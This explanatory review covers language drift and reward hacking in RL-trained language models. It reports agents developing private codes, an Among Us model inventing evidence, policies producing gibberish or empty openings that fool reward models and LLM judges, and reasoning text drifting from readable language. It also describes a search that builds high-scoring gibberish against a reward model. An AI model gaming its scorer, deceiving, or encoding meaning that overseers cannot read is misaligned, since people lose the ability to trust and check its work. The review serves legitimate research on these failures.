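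Some words changed their meaning completely. In one trained pair, the first agent called a child sitting on a rock a "punk", and its partner correctly translated the word as "kind", German for child. A reader who could follow the broken grammar would still have misunderstood the message. The agent wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 development-set captions whose human English version contained "child". None of the training data linked the two words, so the pair must have established the new meaning during the game.

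### Why fluent English was not enough

Lee and colleagues tried to hold the messages near English by adding a second term to the reward. A separate language model, which did not change during the game, scored how probable each message was as English:

$$R_{\text{LM}} = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid \text{message}) + \beta_{\text{LM}} \log p_{\text{LM}}(\text{message})$$

The constant $\beta_{\text{LM}}$ sets the weight given to fluency. With a language model trained on Wikipedia articles (WikiText103), English BLEU recovered from 12.38 to 21.63.

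The fluency term depends only on the message, not on the French sentence it should translate, so the swapping argument still applies to whole sentences. If two captions occur equally often and both agents swap their English versions, the partner still produces the right German and the language model still scores the same sentences equally often, so the average reward is unchanged. The fluency term excludes gibberish codes but still allows many codes in which good English sentences have the wrong meanings.

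The agent's word choices fit this account. With the fluency term, it reproduced periods and "to" 55 to 84 percent of the time. Its success with nouns barely changed, from 38 to 39 percent, and with adjectives it fell from 32 to 21 percent. In the caption about the old man, the message now read almost like English but left out the word "black", and the German left out the color too. The agent also scattered quotation marks through its messages. These are rare in captions but common in the text from which language models learn, so adding them was apparently an easy way to raise the fluency score.

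To tie the messages to their meaning, Lee and colleagues used the photograph that belonged to each caption. A retrieval model, trained beforehand to match pictures with human captions, scored how well the English message fitted the photograph:

$$R_{\text{G}} = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid \text{message}) + \beta_{\text{G}} \log p_{\text{G}}(\text{image} \mid \text{message})$$

Training the two agents does not update this third model. If they swap two captions, the messages no longer match the right photographs and the reward falls. Grounding alone barely improved the English, perhaps because a jumble of the right keywords can still match a picture. Combined with the fluency term, it raised English BLEU to 23.65 and the agent's success with adjectives to 33 percent. Lee and colleagues found no cases like "punk" in the version with both constraints.

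Grounding improved the score by only about 2 points. Individual runs varied by a similar amount, although a paired test on the middle run of each version found a significant difference. Training the language model on image captions instead of Wikipedia helped more. The score then reached 25.05 without any pictures, probably because the model had learned what captions usually describe as well as how English works. Adding grounding raised it to 26.24, less than a point below the score before the game.

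### What human listeners understood

BLEU doesn't measure whether a person could act on a message. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this in their two-picture game, whose computer-made scenes often showed two characters called Mike and Jenny. The speaker, a small recurrent network, began as a captioning model trained on human descriptions. The speaker and a listener network both received a reward of 1 when the listener chose the right picture and −1 when it chose the wrong one. The researchers then gave each speaker's messages to people and collected 400 responses per speaker. The table shows how often listeners chose correctly when the pictures were similar; guessing would give 50 percent.

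| Speaker | Trained partner (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned only from reward, no human language | 98 | 50 |
| Captioning model, no reward | 77 | 78 |
| Captioning model fine-tuned on reward | 82 | 62 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 79 | 69 |
| Captioning and reward trained together | 94 | 71 |
| Frozen captioning model with a reranker | 83 | 86 |

Fine-tuning raised success with the trained partner by 5 points but lowered success with people by 16. The speaker that had never learned human language did best with its partner but was of no use to anyone else. Continued training on captions (fifth row) gave a large gain with the partner, but people still understood the messages less well than those of the original captioning model.

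The reranker in the last row keeps the reward away from the part of the speaker that writes. The captioning model is frozen and proposes 20 captions for the target picture. A small added network learns from the reward which of them to send. In the version that worked best with people, which Lazaridou and colleagues call the noisy channel, the probability of sending caption $c$ is proportional to

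$$p(\text{target} \mid c, \text{both pictures}) \times p(c \mid \text{target})$$

The first factor is the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading $c$, and the second is the probability that the captioning model gives to $c$. Their product favors captions that describe the target naturally and rule out the other picture. People picked the target 86 percent of the time with these captions and 78 percent of the time with captions from the unmodified captioning model, a statistically significant difference.

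Reranking limits drift because the speaker can only send one of 20 captions sampled from the frozen model. No caption can therefore become more than 20 times as probable as it is under that model, and the speaker's KL divergence from it is at most ln 20, or about 3 nats. But if none of the 20 candidates distinguishes the pictures, the reranker cannot write one that does. Lazaridou and colleagues expect the method to work poorly with a general model such as GPT-2, whose samples may not fit the situation at all. The speaker also has to generate 20 captions for every one it sends.

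Fixing the language still did not stop the agents from developing understandings that people did not share. In another experiment, Lazaridou and colleagues limited a reranker to captions people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When only the reranker learned from the reward, the trained partner picked the right picture 88 percent of the time and people did so 92 percent of the time. When the image-processing networks of both agents could also change, the partner's success rose to 96 percent and people's fell to 88 percent. In one example of this change, called pragmatic drift, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the partner still picked the right one.

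Lazaridou and colleagues also retrained several speakers with a fixed listener trained on human captions chosen to tell the pictures apart. The fine-tuned speaker with the KL penalty improved, and its success with people rose from 69 to 75 percent. The noisy-channel reranker barely changed, going from 86 to 87 percent, and the speaker trained on captions and reward together got slightly worse.

### Language models trained together since 2025

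The networks in these experiments were tiny, and their English was weak from the start. Larger models have learned from far more human text, but the swapping argument does not depend on size. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that training agents to cooperate will still push them to drop distinctions their task doesn't need and to adapt their internal representations to each other, but it cites the 2019 translation experiment for drift away from natural language. More recent experiments have had mixed results.

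In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Sarkar, Xia and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models to play a version of *Among Us*. Four crewmates try to identify one impostor, discuss what they have seen and vote on whom to eject. Besides the reward for winning, a crewmate earned a reward for each message, equal to the resulting change in the probability the living crewmates gave to the true impostor. The crewmates also learned directly from the impostor's true identity, which made them better listeners.

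When the KL penalty was too weak, every model trained with reinforcement learning stopped using natural language after a few iterations and wrote random tokens in the discussions. The models also stopped improving at the game, so the tokens were not a private code.

Sarkar and colleagues saw a different failure when all the crewmates learned at once. The crewmates sometimes adopted a convention of producing only blank lines on their turns. The impostor was then the only player who spoke, and everyone voted against the speaker. This strategy won nearly every game in the first round of self-play, but an impostor who knew about it could have defeated it by staying silent. Sarkar and colleagues prevented such conventions by freezing one crewmate, much as Lewis and colleagues had frozen the negotiation partner eight years earlier. A frozen crewmate does not follow new conventions, so the others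 can no longer identify the impostor as the one player who breaks them.

The final models wrote intelligible English, but they sometimes invented evidence to persuade the others. The reward for messages depends on whether listeners come to suspect the right player, and a false statement can achieve that as well as a true one. Sarkar and colleagues do not report how often these failures occurred, so their results show that drift persists in models of this size but cannot establish whether it is weaker than in smaller ones.

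For much larger models, the closest evidence comes from a tool for inspecting a model's internal state. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs made from copies of the same model, for several Claude models up to Opus 4.6. The writer receives an activation, the list of numbers at one point inside the model as it processes a text, and describes it in words. The reader tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The two are trained together, and the writer's reward is higher when the reconstruction error is smaller. This is a reference game with activations in place of pictures, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in the objective requires the descriptions to be readable.

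The descriptions still stayed readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit this to a supervised start, in which both models learned from ordinary summaries of text, and to a KL penalty. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the penalty compares the writer's next-token probabilities with those it had right after the supervised start. During training, the share of the variation in activations that the reader could reconstruct rose from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8, and the writer kept the summaries' layout of short paragraphs with bold headings. These results show that a large pair can improve substantially while its language stays readable. They don't show that size alone would have prevented drift, because the pairs also had the supervised start and the penalty.

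Readable sentences can also carry private meanings. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested for this in small models that processed stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so the truth of every statement was known. Dingeto changed one detail of the writer's description at a time and measured whether the reader's reconstruction got worse. In all five runs of standard training, the reader relied on some false details. In one scenario, part of the writer's sentence was about something the model had not yet read, so those words could not describe it and instead served as a signal to the reader.

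Dingeto then gave the descriptions to a new reader that had never seen the pair's output. For the coded parts of the sentence, the share of details that reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. The drop was not simply due to the new reader being worse, since it could still use the true details, while the false ones worked only between the two models that had learned together.

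Denamganaï looked for the same problem in a released pair for a full-sized language model and did not find it. A model outside the pair paraphrased the descriptions, which should have disrupted the reconstruction if the reader had relied on private signals in the wording. Paraphrasing worsened the reconstruction only 2.1 percent as much as replacing the description with one of a different activation.

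Even so, the descriptions were poor evidence for individual facts. Denamganaï changed one claim in each description to make it false, then used the pair's own reader to compare the two versions. The reader ranked the original higher only 60.2 percent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, against 50 percent by chance. Dingeto tested descriptions from a released pair built on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that only about 2 percent of the specific claims had a detectable effect on the reconstruction, though the test probably missed some. Getting the general topic right was enough to earn the reward, so a fluent description could get its details wrong even if the agents had no private code.

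## Nonsense that scores well with a reward model or automatic metric

When two agents learn together, the one that reads the messages can adapt to odd wording. A reward model or automatic metric usually stays fixed while the policy trains, so the policy cannot develop a private code with it. But every scorer makes mistakes, and a policy gradient update reinforces a text just as strongly when its high score is a mistake. Training therefore favors texts whose scores are too high, and some of those texts are nonsense.

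### Word overlap as a reward

The simplest cases involve ROUGE, a family of formulas that measure how many words a generated summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) trained a recurrent network to summarize news articles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward.

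The table compares three versions on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Five people rated the readability and relevance of each summary from 1 to 10, on a sample of 100 articles.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only, after imitation | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
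| Reward and imitation together | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone gave the best ROUGE-L score and by far the worst readability. The most common fault was a run of short, broken sentences toward the end. One summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button began with two complete sentences and ended with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation-trained model's summary of the same article scored 41.6.

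The formula helps to explain the fragments. If a summary has $s$ words, the human reference has $r$ words and $m$ of them match, the score is

$$F = \frac{2m}{s+r}$$

Adding one more word, which extends the match with probability $p$, changes the expected score to $2(m+p)/(s+r+1)$, which is an increase whenever $p > F/2$. At a ROUGE-L score of 0.39, a word raises the expected score if it has better than about a one-in-five chance of matching, whether or not it belongs to a sentence. Short common words are likely to match, and both "in" and "and" occur in the reference summary of the Button article.

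When Paulus and colleagues used a different overlap formula, ROUGE-2, as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence.

Their remedy was to keep imitating human summaries during reinforcement learning, by minimizing a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma)L_{\text{imitation}}$$

The imitation loss serves as an anchor. The mixed version scored about two points lower on ROUGE-L than the version trained only on the reward, but people rated it the most readable and the most relevant of the three. On New York Times articles, it scored less than 0.2 points lower.

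ROUGE also becomes less informative as summaries get better, even when none of them is nonsense. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often human labelers preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score. The labelers did so about 57 percent of the time for pairs from an imitation-trained model, but only about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, for pairs from a model trained on human feedback.

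### Learned scores on unfamiliar text

A reward model replaces the fixed formula with a network that learns from human choices. People compare two texts for the same prompt $x$, and training adjusts the score $r$ so that the preferred text $y_w$ scores higher than the rejected text $y_l$. The loss for one comparison is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

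This loss depends only on texts that people compared, and most of those are ordinary writing. The scores of other texts are extrapolated from features that worked on ordinary writing. Suppose a network that classifies reviews has learned to add 1 to the log-odds of a positive review for every word like "love" or "easily". That rule works well on real reviews, where such words are scattered among many others. A string of only eight such words would score +8.

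Ziegler and colleagues, whose main model was a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, got text of this kind when they trained without a KL penalty. In their sentiment task, the policy continued book excerpts with 24 tokens of text. They printed two samples for each of three unrelated excerpts, and all six were "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The policy's mean score was about +8.0 on the review classifier's log-odds scale, which corresponds to a 99.97 percent probability of a positive review.

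They also tried an entropy bonus, which is extra reward for unpredictable output. They targeted 30 nats per continuation, which is about the same as choosing among three or four equally likely options for each token. The samples became more varied but were still gibberish, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", because the bonus, unlike a KL penalty, does not favor text that the starting model would be likely to write. The mean score was again about +8.0.

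The same failure has since appeared in a somewhat larger model. *Manifold Percolation* (2025) describes training TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, on a sentiment reward for film reviews. Under standard PPO, the model did well at first, then suddenly collapsed into repetitions such as "Good good good". It received a higher reward than a version that was penalized during training for changes in the overall distribution of its text and stayed coherent.

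A sentiment classifier is easy to fool because it doesn't measure whether a text answers a question. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tested a much stronger scorer, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of +17.5 and random strings of tokens an average of −3.4. But two versions of a reinforcement learning search for high-scoring gibberish found text that averaged +33.6 and +43.8. This gibberish outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt 97.6 percent of the time in one version and every time in the other. A second reward model, built on Qwen3-8B, failed in the same way.

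The reward model therefore scored most gibberish correctly, and a developer who tested it on random strings would have noticed no problem. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 kinds of nonsense score −3 and the last kind scores +30. The average is still about −3, but training pushes the output toward the high-scoring kind as soon as some samples come near it. In the more successful version of the experiment, about 1 percent of the texts already scored higher than GPT-5's answers before training began.

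The score of such text can also change abruptly with its length. In the other version, the gibberish averaged more than +30 at its full length of 2,048 tokens, but only about +7 when Zhang, Huo and colleagues cut it to 1,792.

This was a deliberate attack that used no KL penalty and started from gibberish instead of English. It shows that high-scoring nonsense exists even for a leading reward model and that ordinary GRPO updates can find it. A policy that starts from fluent English could reach such text only if the score kept rising along the way.

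### Fluent text with the wrong content

Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy against a sentiment classifier with a KL penalty. The policy wrote English, but it often sounded like a product review. When one excerpt ended with a woman rising calmly to face a man called Gunnar, the policy continued it with "I love this. I love this whole room." In 77 percent of cases, labelers preferred the continuation from a model trained on 5,000 human comparisons instead of the classifier.

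Human feedback distorted summaries in a different way, by teaching models to copy. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarizers on 60,000 human comparisons, again with a KL penalty. The trained models copied 71 percent of their summary sentences whole from the source on Reddit posts, and 98 percent on CNN and Daily Mail articles. OpenAI's own account of the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives the corresponding figures for the starting model as about 4 and 8 percent.

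Copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 of the trained model's Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 of its news summaries to be accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the starting model on each dataset. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. The labelers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones in 96 percent of cases for Reddit and 84 percent for news. The researchers disagreed with them, and OpenAI suspects that labelers saved time by choosing summaries that copied. The fault was therefore at least partly in the labels, so even a reward model that predicted them perfectly would have rewarded copying.

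Ziegler and colleagues found that a model copied much less after the same feedback training if it had first learned to imitate human summaries. It copied 6 percent of its sentences when summarizing Reddit posts and 30 percent when summarizing news articles.

A programming error in the same project led to much worse text that was still fluent. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, so the training favored whatever labelers disliked most. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Their account makes sense if one flip applied to the whole reward, penalty included, and the other to the penalty alone. With $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty, the result is

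$$-\left(r + \beta \ln\frac{\text{policy}(y)}{\text{start}(y)}\right) = -r - \beta \ln\frac{\text{policy}(y)}{\text{start}(y)}$$

The two sign flips cancelled out, so the penalty still kept the policy near natural language. Without the second flip, the policy would have earned extra reward for moving away from the starting model.

Labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

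Gibberish such as "These These These" scores well because the scorer misjudges text unlike anything in its training data. The explicit output here instead scored well because labelers rated explicit text low, as instructed, and the reversed sign turned their low ratings into high rewards. This could happen without any mistake by the scorer, and the text could still resemble ordinary writing.

A KL penalty strongly discourages bizarre wording but does little against harmful content that the starting model can already write fluently. Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of text with probability $p$, and the policy comes to write only that kind, in the same proportions as before. Each such text is then $1/p$ times as probable as it was, so the KL divergence is $\ln(1/p)$. The published sentiment runs used a KL target of 10 nats. A policy can meet that target while writing only a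 kind of text that appears once in 22,000 of the starting model's continuations. If the policy instead always wrote one fixed string of 24 tokens, each with a starting probability of one in a thousand, the divergence would be 166 nats.

### When better scores mean worse summaries

Stiennon and colleagues measured how far a policy can optimize against a reward model before its summaries get worse. They trained several policies against an early version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written summaries of the same Reddit posts.

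The summaries improved with light optimization against the reward model. As optimization continued, labelers' preference for them fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, until policies with higher scores produced summaries that people liked less. This over-optimization would not have been visible to a developer who watched only the reward, which rose steadily throughout.

The most heavily optimized policy, about 250 nats from its starting model, summarized a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". All eight samples in the appendix follow much the same template. They contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and end in a plea such as "pls halp", and several include the made-up word "thoghtwise".

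The summaries had a limit of 48 tokens, so 250 nats is at least 5.2 nats per token. On average, each token was about 180 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues' final policies were much closer to the starting model, at 14 nats for the 6.7-billion-parameter version and 18 for the 1.3-billion-parameter one. For a 48-token summary, that is 0.3 to 0.4 nats per token, or an average factor of 1.3 to 1.5. Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time.

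Stiennon and colleagues note that the over-optimized summaries still give the rough gist of the post. For example, the summary of a post about a broken fridge mentions the landlord and the delayed repair. This failure is milder than that of the sentiment policy, which wrote the same string for every prompt. One likely reason is that the reward model was trained on comparisons between summaries of the same post, so a summary still had to relate to the post to score well. The gist was sometimes wrong, however. One user complained that a replacement at work spent all day watching Netflix, but the summary described an employee who kept putting off a replacement.

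Some features of the template match known biases of the reward models. Stiennon and colleagues tested the 1.3-billion-parameter version on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where users do not normally ask for advice. Adding "What should I do?" to the end of a human summary still raised its score about two-thirds of the time. The reward models were also biased toward longer summaries. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, the models scored the improved version higher about two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it about three-quarters of the time. Over many updates, a small bias of this kind can lead the trained model to use a fixed phrase.

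Despite these weaknesses, the reward model judged ordinary text well. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model picked the correct version about 97 percent of the time. Its accuracy on small edits to normal summaries did not predict what happened at 250 nats.

### Wrong answers that are not gibberish

An experiment with arithmetic puzzles separates the effect of a flawed scorer from the effect of training without an anchor. In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters from scratch to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, given 2, 3, 4 and 6 and the target 24, it could write "4+6=10,10-2=8,8*3=24". After supervised training, it solved 43.5 percent of new puzzles of the types it had practiced.

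A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could compare a perfect reward with a learned one. They trained the reward model on the supervised model's answers, as marked by the program. At first, the reward model was nearly as useful as the program. When it chose the best of five answers to familiar types of puzzles, 60 percent of its choices were correct, compared with 61.9 percent when the program chose.

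On unfamiliar types, giving the reward model more answers to choose from improved accuracy only slightly. Going from five to twenty answers raised accuracy from 14.4 to 26.9 percent when the program chose, but only from 10.5 to 12.7 percent when the reward model did. The extra answers included more correct ones, but also more wrong ones that scored well.

Reinforcement learning widened this gap. PPO kept improving on both familiar and unfamiliar puzzles when the program supplied the reward, even with no KL penalty. But accuracy quickly fell to zero when the reward model supplied it and there was no restriction on how far the policy could move. Late in training, the policy tended to repeat certain wrong answers that the reward model gave moderate to high scores. PPO had worked without an anchor when the reward was correct, so the collapse depended on errors in the learned reward.

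The printed samples contain no gibberish. One response, which was supposed to reach 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 6, read "6*3=18, 7-3=4, 18+4=22". Every step is correct arithmetic, but the total is wrong. The model had learned little beyond this notation, so the result is weaker evidence of what happens to a pretrained model's English. But it shows that a policy can lose all its accuracy while its text still looks normal, so developers cannot rely on strange wording to detect over-optimization.

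### Nonsense that fools language-model judges

Many developers now use a language model as the scorer. This judge receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and marks the response correct or incorrect. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered a weakness in this method by accident when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The policy had learned to write only an opening, such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, consistently marked these responses correct, even though they contained no answer and it had the reference answer for comparison.

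Zhao and colleagues then gave such responses to a range of judges. The table shows how often four of the judges accepted two of the responses on one set of general questions.

| Judge | "Thought process:" (%) | A single colon (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 28.9 | 4.7 |
| o1 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Claude 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A stronger judge helps, but within a model family larger judges were often easier to fool. Asking a judge to reason before deciding did not reliably prevent this either. Training judges on examples of the failure worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 first sentences from ordinary solutions, labeled them as wrong answers and added them to a judge's training data. The new judges rejected nearly all the empty responses, although the larger one still accepted some about 5 percent of the time on one dataset.

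Such a repair covers only the kinds of nonsense developers know about. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes a policy that exploited a 3-billion-parameter judge with overlong replies, needless questions and word-for-word repetition of earlier turns. Better filtering and a reward based on length stopped some of these tricks, but others appeared. All of them worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use as the judge during training.

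Open-ended writing has no reference answer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote stories and learned from a reward based on its own judgments. Its repetition score rose from 11.5 to 13.6, and stray tokens appeared in otherwise normal prose. One story began by saying that a reporter "had covered small-town oddities for", with a few meaningless symbols in place of the next word. A modified method that compared stories in pairs and introduced the criteria gradually lowered the repetition score to 7.5.

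Whether training finds a flaw depends partly on how often the policy encounters it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies this by first teaching policies to occasionally produce a suspect type of response, such as random characters with no mathematics in them. If about 4 percent of a policy's responses are of one type, and the judge wrongly accepts a tenth of those, the policy gets about one undeserved reward per update, or about 300 over 300 updates. Another policy in the study had learned to exploit a deliberately flawed judge after roughly that many rewards.

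### The goblins in ChatGPT

A small flaw in a reward can affect a widely used product without making its text incoherent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent and of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time, but users and staff noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

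OpenAI traced the goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. Only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses used it, but those responses contained 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as any other. The instructions explained part of this, and the rest came from a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. Among answers to the same task, this reward tended to favor those with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI examined.

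Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as creature words became more common with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The habit could also spread through reused text, because some of the models' outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning. Many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained "goblin" or "gremlin", and OpenAI also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the overused words. It does not report a run without the recycled examples, so it is unclear how much of the spread they caused.

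OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, telling the model not to mention them.

Like the "pls halp" summaries, the goblins began with a scorer that gave slightly higher scores to a certain wording. But the goblin answers remained fluent, and the word "goblin" kept its usual meaning. Any earlier version of the model could have written such metaphors, so the change was in how often they appeared. The increase also didn't depend on text unlike anything the scorer was trained on, because a playful goblin metaphor is a fair example of the style the reward was meant to encourage.

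Such a change adds very little KL divergence. Suppose a word's probability at each token rises 175 percent, from 1 in 100,000 to 2.75 in 100,000. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, the divergence is about 0.01 nats. A penalty strong enough to prevent this change would also block almost everything else that training is supposed to teach.

Recycled examples can also weaken an anchor. If the fine-tuning examples already contain too many goblins, the model learns the habit by imitation, and the next round of reinforcement learning starts from that model. A KL penalty measured from it would then penalize changes that remove the goblins.

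## Drift in the reasoning text of models rewarded only for correct answers

Developers now train reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer, for example by comparing it with the correct answer to a math problem. The program never processes the reasoning, so it can't mistake nonsense for good writing, as a reward model can, or learn to act on a private code, as a partner agent can. The reasoning text still drifts in some of these models, and researchers disagree about how often this happens and why.

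### Why an answer check leaves the reasoning free

Suppose the policy writes a chain of thought $z$ and then an answer $y$. The direction in which a policy gradient update moves the parameters has two parts:

$$\nabla\log\pi(z,y\mid x) = \nabla\log\pi(z\mid x) + \nabla\log\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

If the answer is right, the update makes the same reasoning more probable and also makes the right answer more probable after that reasoning. The model is therefore both sender and receiver in a communication game. Its early tokens are the message, and its later tokens depend on how it interprets them. When an odd phrase appears in a successful attempt, the update makes the phrase more common and strengthens its link to the right answer. Word meanings can then shift, as they did in the translation game.

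Sullivan and Koller give an example from a Llama model with one billion parameters. In the problem, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 less a 30 percent discount. The trained model wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", mistaking the grooming bill for the cost of the dog, then subtracted $30 and gave the correct answer, $70. The check compares only the final answer with the correct one, so it does not catch the mistake in the wording.

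The reasoning text still has to be useful to the model. If the model can't solve a multi-step problem without writing down intermediate results, text that loses those results will lead to wrong answers, and training will make such text rarer. This keeps the necessary information in the text, but it doesn't keep the text readable to people.

Even that constraint disappears when the model can answer without its reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle. To measure how much the reasoning mattered, they cut the text off after each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full text. A score near zero on this measure means the answer was settled before the reasoning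 began. The score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning was sufficient for another model to reach an answer. GPT-4o-mini answered once from the reasoning alone and once with the question added, and the reasoning counted as sufficient if the two answers agreed. Sufficiency fell on 17 tasks. In a matrix puzzle, for instance, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. When they then trained the original model to answer directly, without reasoning, it did about as well or better on the tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15.

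But on the tasks with the largest improvements, where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, both scores reliably went up. Rewarding only correct answers can therefore favor reasoning that a reader can use, if the model needs that reasoning to succeed.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The first large public example of drift under RLVR was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from about 16 percent to over 70 percent, but the reasoning became harder to read. Sullivan and Koller quote DeepSeek's description, "poor readability and language mixing", which refers in particular to switches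 between English and Chinese.

A KL penalty in DeepSeek's version of GRPO weakly anchored the run. Its coefficient was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 updates. The penalty therefore measured distance from V3-Base only for the first 400 of roughly 10,000 updates, and from a more recent version of the policy after that. Like PPO's clipping, it could slow the policy's drift but did not limit the total drift.

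For R1, the model it meant people to use, DeepSeek took extra steps to make the reasoning readable. It first fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of readable examples of long reasoning. During reinforcement learning it then added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

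DeepSeek tested this reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without it, the reasoning mixed languages more and more as training went on, while with it the language stayed stable. Math scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

Sullivan and Koller take this loss in performance as support for their argument that limiting drift limits performance. The support is weak, because the loss was small and adding almost any second goal to a reward can reduce performance on the first. They also doubt that language mixing is drift, since bilingual people do it too. V3-Base had learned from large amounts of English and Chinese, so each part of a mixed sentence could be ordinary, and a reader who knew both languages could often follow it.

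### Three theorems about drift

In October 2026 Sullivan and Koller published what they believe are the first formal proofs that RLVR permits unlimited drift and that supervised fine-tuning does not. Their measure of drift, KL(human language || policy), is an average over the prompts $x$ that people would write:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

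Both distributions cover the chain of thought and the answer together. The theorems treat a training run as any sequence of policies in which, for RLVR, the expected reward never falls or, for SFT, the average loss on the example texts never rises. This definition does not describe how gradient updates change a model, so the theorems are about what the two objectives allow.

Drift under RLVR has no upper limit (Theorem 1). The proof constructs an extreme policy that always responds to a prompt with the chain of thought people would be least likely to write, followed by the most likely correct answer. Mixing more and more of this policy into the starting model never lowers the reward below its starting value, but it shrinks the probability of every other text toward zero and makes the drift grow without limit.

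The proof still works if the extreme policy always writes the same model solution in clear English, because $\mathrm{LD}$ also counts the loss of everything else that people write. So although the theorem shows that an answer check permits gibberish, an infinite $\mathrm{LD}$ does not imply that the text is gibberish.

By Theorem 2, drift under SFT has a finite upper limit that depends on the starting model and the distribution of the example texts. The limit can be enormous because it includes the largest ratio between any text's probability in human language and its probability in the training data. If every token of just one 100-token text is twice as likely in human language as in the training data, the ratio for that text is $2^{100}$, and the limit is at least $10^{30}$ nats. A model could degrade badly and still stay within a limit that large.

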